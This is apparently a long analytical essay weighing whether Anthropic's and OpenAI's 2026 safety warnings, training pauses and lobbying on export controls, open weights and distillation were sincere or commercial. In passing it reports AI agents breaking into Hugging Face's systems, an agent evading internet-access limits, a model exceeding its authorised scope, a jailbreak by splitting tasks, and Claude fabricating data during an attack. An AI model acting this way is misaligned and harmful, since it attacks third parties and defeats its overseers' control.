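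Anthropic's tests supported the same conclusion. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker products. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers no added capability. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Moussouris independently backed it. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reported that more than 100 security experts and technology executives also asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could do such work too and that the ban deprived defenders of good tools.

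Officials had a different complaint. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government oversight of advanced models. Anthropic welcomed it, then released Fable 5 before the government had created the body to do the checking. "They screwed us", one official told Axios. According to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science advisory council, said the controls were meant to make Anthropic fix a jailbreak it had refused to fix. Anthropic answered that it had tested the safeguards with the US government in the weeks before the launch. It had also said publicly that probably no developer could prevent every jailbreak.

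Talks lasted two weeks. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners" (quoted in Engadget, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026). According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days offline.

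In return, Anthropic added a classifier that it said blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic and Moussouris were right about the jailbreak, the classifier added very little protection. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

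### When officials believe the warnings

Anthropic had spent months telling officials that models of this class were dangerous. Stan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* that no company had done more to warn the public about its own technology, or had seen its warnings "turned against it quite so brutally". Willison thought the warnings had helped cause the order, because officials without technical training had heard for months that models able to "craft cyber attacks" were uniquely dangerous, and now seemed ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code.

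Anthropic's position was consistent but hard to convey. It had claimed that the model was dangerous without safeguards, and in June it claimed that the safeguards worked and that this jailbreak barely weakened them. But an official who remembered the first claim could suspect the company of playing down a danger once it threatened sales. Amodei had said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death".

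Officials deciding whether to act had no agreed way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a serious one. Anthropic had supplied far more evidence that its models were powerful than guidance on judging how serious a jailbreak was. It proposed a way to do this only when the controls ended. Experts would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion because it added little to existing tools.

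Anthropic had also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* repeated this but objected that the order did not follow a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". The order had some of the faults that users had found in Fable 5, since the government withheld its evidence and restricted far more people than the danger could justify. Critics may still find it convenient that Anthropic supports this power in general but opposed its first use against the company. Zvi thought the case against the model was baseless, but he still believed that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked.

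Some observers suspected the government of a pretext. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. In March Judge Rita Lin questioned whether the stated reason for that designation was genuine. Ball, who had condemned the hidden limit days before the export order, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme caution about national security. Zvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* quotes him calling it "simply cartoonish". The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein considered the order legally plausible, but that does not settle the government's motive.

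The suspension is poor evidence about whether Anthropic's warnings were sincere, because the company did not choose it and tried to prevent it. But it does show that warnings can be expensive, since Anthropic lost general sales of its best model for 18 days while preparing to list its shares. A developer that exaggerates danger to attract customers risks persuading a government to suspend the product.

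The settlement may also have given Anthropic some influence. The company began drafting the common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and hoped it would become a basis for industry-wide rules. It invited other developers to join and asked for regulation that applied equally to all developers. Smaller companies would still have reason to look closely at a standard that their largest competitors began drafting.

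## Open-weight models and distillation: warnings that would also hinder rivals

A developer loses sales when it restricts its own model, but if it asks the government to restrict everyone's models, it may lose less than its competitors and could even benefit. Anthropic's critics make this argument most forcefully about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These models are cheap alternatives to Claude, and Anthropic's executives often warn about them.

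### The argument and its gap

The charge of regulatory capture usually has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A company warns of a danger.
2. The remedy would burden the company's rivals more than the company.
3. The company lobbies for the remedy.
4. Therefore the warning is a means of getting the remedy.

The fact that a warning would hinder a firm's rivals does not show that the warning is a pretext. Suppose a firm that makes fireproof cladding warns that its rivals' foam cladding burns too easily, and lobbies for a ban on foam. All of this could be true whether the owner invented the danger to win business or founded the firm because they had seen a building burn.

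Lobbying for a remedy that would hurt rivals is still some evidence of a bad motive. Suppose 90% of cynical companies would do it, and 60% of sincere ones would too, because they believe in the remedy. An observer who began by giving cynicism a 50% chance should then raise it to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. That is a much smaller shift than people who accuse companies of cynicism usually claim.

Conduct that is rare among sincere companies would be stronger evidence of pretext. For example, a company might reject a remedy that protected people just as well without hindering its rivals, or lose interest in a rule once it would apply to its own models. Its internal messages might describe the warnings as a way to get a law passed. Support for rules that burden the company more than its competitors would be evidence of sincerity.

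How often a company warns about AI is weak evidence of whether its warnings are sincere. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reported a Financial Times count of the words that Anthropic and Amodei published in 2026. About five in every 1,000 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. The count confirms that Anthropic warns a great deal, but it would do so whether it feared the technology or wanted to hinder its rivals.

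### Sacks and Clark, October 2025

The best-known version of the charge was a reply to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech given at a conference in Berkeley. Clark said that AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and that he was "deeply afraid". He described a new Claude model that sometimes seemed aware of being a tool. He also called it excellent at coding, and details like that lead people to keep interpreting such warnings as marketing.

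David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and also a venture capitalist, answered on X the day after Clark published the text. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

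Clark's speech is an odd example of this. He asked the public to force AI companies, including his own, to share data on jobs, users' mental health and misaligned systems, but he did not ask for licences or limits on open-weight models. Sacks was probably thinking of California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to be more transparent and protects whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* traced the quarrel to that law. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that thresholds could protect start-ups.

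Amodei (2025) pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Anthropic's own revenue was then running at $7 billion a year. So this law, at least, does not burden the start-ups Sacks said he was defending more than it burdens Anthropic.

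The charge that safety rules hinder rivals is less clearly false when the rivals are large. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety protocols, and Anthropic had already published its safety framework, so the rule creates little extra work for it. The same is true of any firm that adopts a practice early and then wants it made compulsory, and it is compatible with either concern for safety or a wish to hinder rivals.

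Amodei also cited as a sacrifice Anthropic's decision to stop selling to companies under Chinese control, which he said cost it significant short-term revenue, though he gave no figure. The ban also benefits Anthropic, because it makes it harder for Chinese developers to study Claude.

### LeCun and the espionage report, November 2025

A month later, the dispute turned from a speech to the factual claims in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company described how attackers had used Claude to break into computer networks, and said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work.

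Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." In the same post, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*, LeCun accused them of using "dubious studies so that open-source models are regulated out of existence".

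LeCun claimed that the study was weak and that its purpose was to suppress open models. The first claim had considerable support among security researchers. The Stack reported that they wanted indicators of compromise, the traces of an attack that defenders search for in their own networks, such as domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Anthropic published none. It wrote that the attackers had connected Claude to open-source scanning and password-cracking tools, but did not name them. A specialist who writes as djnn complained that little in the report was verifiable and that it gave security teams no way to recognise an AI attacker. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

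A company investigating spies may have reasons to hold some details back, but Anthropic could at least have matched the attackers' behaviour to a standard catalogue of techniques, as OpenAI's report on misuse did that October. Five weeks before Anthropic's report, the security firm Volexity had published both the indicators and the techniques of a group it linked to China and believed was using language models.

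The figure of 80 to 90% is also hard to assess. Anthropic based it on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*. Those records cover what passed through Claude but presumably not what the attackers did by hand on their own machines, and without that nobody can reliably calculate Claude's share of the work.

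Researchers had reason for doubt as early as 2024, when Anthropic's head of security, Jason Clinton, claimed that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, then showed that the model appeared to have invented both the bug and the fix in Clinton's example.

However, Anthropic also disclosed a flaw that an advertiser would have left out. Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the attacks. Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* quotes this passage. Later events also made the general story more believable. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could sometimes complete AISI's simulated network attack without human help. But it was a much stronger model, so its success does not confirm the estimate for the 2025 campaign.

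LeCun's claim about purpose is much weaker. The attackers used Claude, a closed model, and got past its safeguards by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. A company trying to frighten senators about open models would be unlikely to choose an example in which its own product did the damage. The episode could still be used to argue against open weights, because Anthropic noticed the attack by seeing the traffic, and nobody can monitor a model that runs on the attacker's own computers.

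LeCun also had a stake, since Meta had made its name in AI partly with open-weight models. But his later conduct suggests he was sincere. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that in June 2026, after leaving Meta, he attacked the US government's order against Anthropic's own models and compared it to banning the printing press.

### The open-weights letter, July 2026

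In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price. Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, which means training K3 on that model's answers. The administration was considering sanctions and a trade blacklist that would have stopped many American companies from using Chinese models.

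On 24 July, 25 companies led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter asking Washington not to do this. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the original signatories (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI signed within hours and Google soon after. Within two weeks the letter had more than 270 signatories, and Anthropic was the only leading American developer of closed models that had not signed.

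Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control after releasing the weights and cannot easily trace modified versions. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and fix faults in open models. They describe distillation as a widely used technique and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying, without sweeping restrictions.

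Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic, writing that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calling models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said "has never been my goal", and would not hinder terrorists or hostile armies. He asked instead for stricter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against "industrial-scale distillation", and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

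He agreed with the signatories that open weights strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine would take years to make and distribute. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* argued that testing and a crackdown on distillation could severely restrict open models without a formal ban, and that Anthropic wanted to "pull up the ladder behind itself". Whether testing would have that effect depends on what the tests require. If a model passes when its safeguards stop dangerous requests, a closed model with a good classifier can pass, but an equally capable open-weight model would fail because anyone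 who downloads it can remove the safeguards. Amodei wrote that testing should show whether the extra risk of open models is real and can be reduced, but he did not say what should happen to a model that fails. If nobody could release a failed model, the rule would amount to a ban on the most capable open-weight models.

Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and another company, AE Studio, on training models in separable parts, which might make open-weight models safer to release. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that only wanted open models off the market would have little reason to work on it.

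The signatories had interests too. Shepard (2026) observed that wider use of open models would sell more of Nvidia's chips. The capture argument applies equally to them. Nvidia warns that restrictions would make America lose its lead, and it lobbies for a policy that would help Nvidia more than it would help Anthropic. If this proves that Nvidia is insincere, the same reasoning proves that Anthropic is, and vice versa.

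The letter also did not oblige its signatories to publish any models, and OpenAI and Google continued to sell access to closed ones. Two days before it appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's signature is therefore weak evidence of how its private position differed from Anthropic's.

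### Misra, Bryan and the size of the gap

A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, quoted two academics who disagreed about Anthropic. Vishal Misra, vice dean of computing and AI at Columbia University's engineering school, praised its products but said its statements on risk did not hold up to scrutiny. "They create a scare in the general public around these models," he said, and the fear "gives them leverage to get regulations done in their favor". Kevin Bryan, who studies innovation at the University of Toronto, defended the company. He said many people share its worry about open-sourcing the most advanced models, and with good reason. "Once the model's out, that's it," he said, because users immediately get past the safeguards of any open model.

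Bryan is right that a developer cannot recall published weights or rely on safeguards that users can strip out. But this matters only when a model can do serious harm, and Misra complained that Anthropic exaggerates the harm. Bryan's point also doesn't settle whether the motive is commercial, since a company can profit from a fear that other people share.

Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply includes a measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at dangerous tasks such as hacking. Amodei wrote only that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. AISLE's test of cheap models after the Mythos announcement suggests the gap can be small for spotting a known bug in a short piece of code, but the test did not cover writing working attacks.

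Knowing exactly how far open models lag behind closed ones would not settle the argument about motives. If the lag is three months, dangerous abilities will soon be free to download, which strengthens the safety case for testing those models. Anthropic's paying customers will also soon have a free alternative, which strengthens its commercial reason to want the tests. If the lag is three years, both reasons are weak. Because both grow stronger as the gap narrows, a company's alarm at a strong open rival will look suspicious even if the danger is real.

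### Distillation, and a commercial motive stated openly

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, perhaps millions, and trains its own model to give similar answers. This takes far less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch. Developers routinely do it with their own models, and the signatories of the letter were right to call it normal. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

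A safety argument against distillation is that the copy can acquire the original model's abilities without its misuse classifiers. Amodei relied mainly on a national security argument, that distillation lets China build better models than its supply of chips would otherwise allow.

Of everything Anthropic asked for, action against distillation most plainly serves its commercial interests, since a laboratory that spends billions on training wants to stop others from copying the result cheaply. Critics also found the complaint hypocritical. Mark Suman, who runs the AI start-up Maple, told the Journal that Anthropic had itself distilled "the entire Internet without paying royalties", and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) recalled its $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. This hypocrisy makes Anthropic a poor advocate for intellectual property, but it has no bearing on whether distilled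 models are dangerous.

OpenAI had handled a similar conflict of motives more openly. In September 2024 it released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and showed users only a summary of that reasoning. The full version would have been excellent material for distillation, because a rival could have trained a model on o1's method as well as its answers. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI explained that it had weighed user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option to monitor the reasoning. Its case for monitoring was about safety. OpenAI did not want to train the model to make its reasoning presentable, because the unfiltered text might reveal whether the model was trying to manipulate someone, and it did not want to show that text to users.

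OpenAI did not say how much each reason mattered, so outsiders could not tell whether it would have hidden the reasoning for safety alone. But because OpenAI had disclosed its commercial motive, they could object to it directly. Anthropic made such objections harder when it presented Fable 5's hidden limit on AI-development help chiefly as a safeguard. If Anthropic had said that action on distillation would protect both national security and its own revenue, its critics would have had less to expose.

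### Who would bear the costs

Sacks repeated his accusation in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones. Sacks then wrote that a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the exchange and sides with Amodei on regulation. Kahn wrote that restaurant chains cope with food-safety rules more easily than family businesses do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants.

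Whether Amodei's description is accurate varies from one proposal to the next.

| Measure Anthropic supported | Who would bear most of the cost | Likely effect on Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety protocols (SB 53) | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Small, because it already published its own |
| Independent tests every six months (Massachusetts bill) | Frontier developers, including Anthropic | A real cost, though easier for a rich company to carry |
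| Mandatory testing before release | Frontier developers, and above all those who publish capable open weights | Favourable if removable safeguards count as a failure |
| Action on large-scale distillation | Developers who copy, and the businesses that use their cheap models | Favourable |
| Tighter chip controls | Chinese developers and American chipmakers | Favourable, by slowing Chinese rivals |

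The Massachusetts bill is the best evidence for Amodei. It would have required public reports on the tests and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Axios reported on 22 July that OpenAI had endorsed a version without these provisions. Anthropic was therefore asking for stricter supervision of itself than OpenAI, its closest competitor, wanted.

Fixed costs still weigh more on smaller companies. Suppose testing costs $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million a year, but about 0.015% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year by August 2026. Exemptions remove this problem for companies below a threshold but not for those just above it. But a developer near the frontier already spends so much on computing that the price of a test would rarely keep it from competing. For developers of open-weight models,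 failing the test is a bigger risk than the expense.

Amodei's description fits the proposals on distillation least well. AI Central's *Cui Bono* recounts that 179 start-ups wrote to the White House two days before the larger companies' letter, saying that their survival as businesses depended on access to foreign open-weight models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would also be a "big problem for doing research". Amodei opposed cutting off that access, but a serious penalty for distillation could cut it off anyway if it fell on the companies that make the models.

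Anthropic's private requests to officials would be better evidence than any of its public posts. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that both Anthropic and OpenAI had discussed Chinese open-weight models, and potential restrictions on the companies behind them, with Trump administration officials. A record of those meetings would support Amodei's account if it showed that Anthropic argued against a blacklist, and would support Sacks's case more strongly than anything he has published if it showed that Anthropic argued for one.

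## Paused training and shelved releases at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but in November it announced that it was delaying the training of its next model. Between those dates OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release in October. A developer gives up more by stopping work than by issuing a warning, so these decisions should be better evidence of sincerity. The strength of that evidence depends on what each company gave up, and most of what outsiders know about that comes from the companies themselves.

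### Promises that changed

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. It committed the company to hold back any model it judged too risky until sufficient protections were in place, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The February 2026 version made pausing conditional. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

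A reasonable argument for this condition is that if one company stops while equally capable rivals carry on, one of them will soon build the dangerous model, and may take less care over it. But the condition means a company promises to pause only when it is far enough ahead to lose little by pausing. Amodei himself says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so depending on what counts as a significant lead, a company could be exempt from pausing nearly all the time.

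Anthropic had changed a smaller promise before. In 2023 it committed to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, Obsolete found no full definition of the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 framework "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current framework defined the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4, but the framework lacked the detailed warning tests the company had also promised. The main list of revisions on Anthropic's website did not mention that the company had dropped the commitment, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed the change.

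Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended such revisions in general before either dispute. He argued that research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them, as they do with their products. He expected early commitments to be vague and poorly justified, and suggested that critics look instead at how often companies revise them and whether they list the open questions and eventually resolve them.

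This is a good reason to expect changes, but it doesn't justify every change. If companies revise their promises because they understand the risks better, some promises should become stricter. The condition Anthropic added in February concerns competition, and the company already had competitors when it made the original promise.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined a different set of promises, eight commitments that sixteen companies signed between July 2023 and July 2024 on matters such as testing models for danger and protecting their weights. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon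 all scored at least 60%.

The sixteen companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17% across the three indicators for this commitment, and eleven scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues gave a point only when they found documents showing that the company had done what it promised, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security might describe none of it, to avoid helping thieves. The scores therefore measure how much outsiders can verify. They can verify very little about weight security, which was one of Anthropic's two stated reasons for delaying training in November.

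### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause covered two weeks of work to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

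METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published reports on the incident on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI did not choose when the danger became public. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI attributed it to its own system. With Mythos, by contrast, Anthropic found the danger, decided when to announce it and supplied most of the early evidence. A company has much less control over publicity about a danger when a victim discovers it first.

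OpenAI paused training again in late September. After an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, the company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. KTVU reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

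Marketing is a poor explanation for OpenAI's decision to hold the model back. Businesses want AI agents that follow instructions, so telling them that the new model sometimes exceeds its instructions is a strange way to sell it. But OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason for doing so, because customers would complain about an agent that did things they had not asked for, and some might sue. The decision suggests that OpenAI took its test results seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the company would give up profit to protect the public.

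OpenAI also reduced the cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra by releasing a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at about the same time. Suppose a customer would have spent $100 a month on GPT-6.1 Astra and instead spends $80 on Sol and the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched in early September. OpenAI loses $20 a month, and would lose the full $100 only if the customer left for a competitor.

Some customers probably did leave. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had become "the clearly best offering", at least until OpenAI released version 6.2 of Astra and Sol. If he is right, OpenAI lacked its strongest competitor to Opus 5.5 during a close contest for business customers, though perhaps only for months. Releasing Sol is consistent with OpenAI's safety explanation if Sol passed the tests that Astra failed. Comparing the two models' results would show whether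 it did.

### What Anthropic told the public and investors

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, before OpenAI's second pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his position had hardened because developers were increasingly using AI to build its successors and because agents in the attack on Hugging Face had gone well beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents of this kind could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that slowing down to gain even "an extra year or two" for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

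Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described reactions ranging from "this is a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to the view that developers should stop altogether. He chose to take Amodei's worries at face value. Within a week, cynics could cite The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), in which three sources said that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its share offering to counter OpenAI's momentum. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay.

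Anthropic had not promised to stop releasing models, so releasing Opus 5.5 broke no commitment. But the release shows how little the September proposal required of Anthropic while its competitors had agreed only to evaluators. In June, Anthropic had also offered to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. The newsletter Tech Trenches called that offer "a pledge that never has to be kept".

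Anthropic's October prospectus presented a training delay as a business risk and warned that such pauses could delay revenue, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* reports that the disclosure is on page 52 of 335 and that Anthropic might stop stages of development again if it found its security insufficient.

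Listing a delay among the risks in Anthropic's prospectus does not mean that the managers expected it to cost much. Nearly a third of the prospectus concerns risks, and companies commonly disclose a wide range of them, as Jay Ritter of the University of Florida noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Anthropic's prospectus fits poorly with a simple version of the marketing reading. If fear sells shares, Anthropic should have emphasised the danger most in the document it wrote for potential buyers. CBS News did find a reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He concluded that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. A defender of the marketing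 reading could answer that lawyers shape a prospectus, and that investors also read Amodei's essays.

He also found that Anthropic's core business plan was "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. In the November essay, Amodei called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI design the next AI entirely by itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because people can use AI heavily in research while still directing it. But someone who read only the prospectus would get a quite different idea of how fast Anthropic wanted to go than someone who read only the essay.

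### The delay of at least six weeks

The prospectus gave only the risk of theft as the reason for the delay. The essay of 30 November, which announced that pretraining would move from November to January, also cited the quality of the model's alignment. Protecting weights from theft also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so even a company with no interest in safety would want to do it. Delaying a model to improve its alignment is less obviously commercial.

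The prospectus and the essay probably describe the same delay. Both concern the pretraining of a new frontier model, both cite the theft of weights, and "more than a month" is consistent with at least six weeks. However, neither NDTV's report on the prospectus nor the published accounts of the essay establish that the delay is the same. If it is, Anthropic had chosen the delay before it listed its shares and had told prospective buyers about it.

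*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists several changes at Anthropic besides the pause in general release of new frontier models. The company had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

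Lotz reported that Amodei said neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the training delay. A voluntary delay is better evidence of sincerity than one forced by public embarrassment, which is roughly what happened to OpenAI in August. But a voluntary delay is also harder to verify, because no outside party experienced the event Anthropic was trying to prevent, whereas Hugging Face could confirm the break-in that led to OpenAI's pause.

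Outsiders cannot check the 14-day wait any better than they can check the training dates, as Tech Trenches objected. Anthropic exempts safety work and decides what counts as safety work, and the essay does not mention anyone checking which jobs used the new model during those two weeks.

Anthropic also decides when the training delay ends. Amodei wrote that the company would extend it if its progress by January was not satisfactory, but he left the company to judge what counts as satisfactory. Unlike the June offer, this delay did not depend on rivals doing the same, which makes it a more serious commitment. Still, without a published list of what must be ready by January, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic met its standard or lowered it.

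Both companies had products to sell throughout.

| Developer | What it held back in 2026 | What it launched around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training, August | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model, November to January | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November |

The new products show that the pauses did not interrupt current sales, but a delay in pretraining still reduces later revenue because the next model arrives late. thezvi gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. If growth continued at that rate and the delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be 1 − 1.45^(−6/13), or about 16%, lower than without the delay. At third-quarter levels, that would be about $2.7 billion a quarter.

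The true cost is probably much smaller, because existing models can also attract new customers. Amodei also acknowledged in his notes that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But the estimate leaves out customers who might switch to a rival with a newer model. The staff transfers are a further expense. They involve only about 2% of a workforce of roughly 5,300, or more than 100 people, but senior researchers who work on safeguards cannot spend the same hours on the next model.

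Anthropic is legally liable for the prospectus, so it is unlikely to have invented the delay. But the statement that it chose to wait could be true whatever its reasons were.

The newsletter's writer finds it suspicious that every warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. Anthropic had so many such events that some coincidences were likely. Six of them were the confidential draft prospectus on 1 June, the launches of 9 June, 22 September and 9 November, the public prospectus on 26 October and the listing on 19 November. About half the days from June to November fall within eleven days of at least one of these six. Three essays published on random dates would all fall that close roughly one time in eight, and more often counting Anthropic's other launches. The pattern is therefore slight evidence of planning. It might also have an innocent cause, since a developer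 that has just tested a stronger model has both a product to launch and a new reason to worry.

### Rewards for slowing down

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Tech Trenches concluded that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost".

The share price cannot support that conclusion. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, before the shares traded, so investors who had read it already knew most of the essay's information about the schedule. If the delay lowered the company's value, the price probably reflected that from the first day. The pause in releases, the staff transfers and Amodei's proposals for a law were newer on 30 November.

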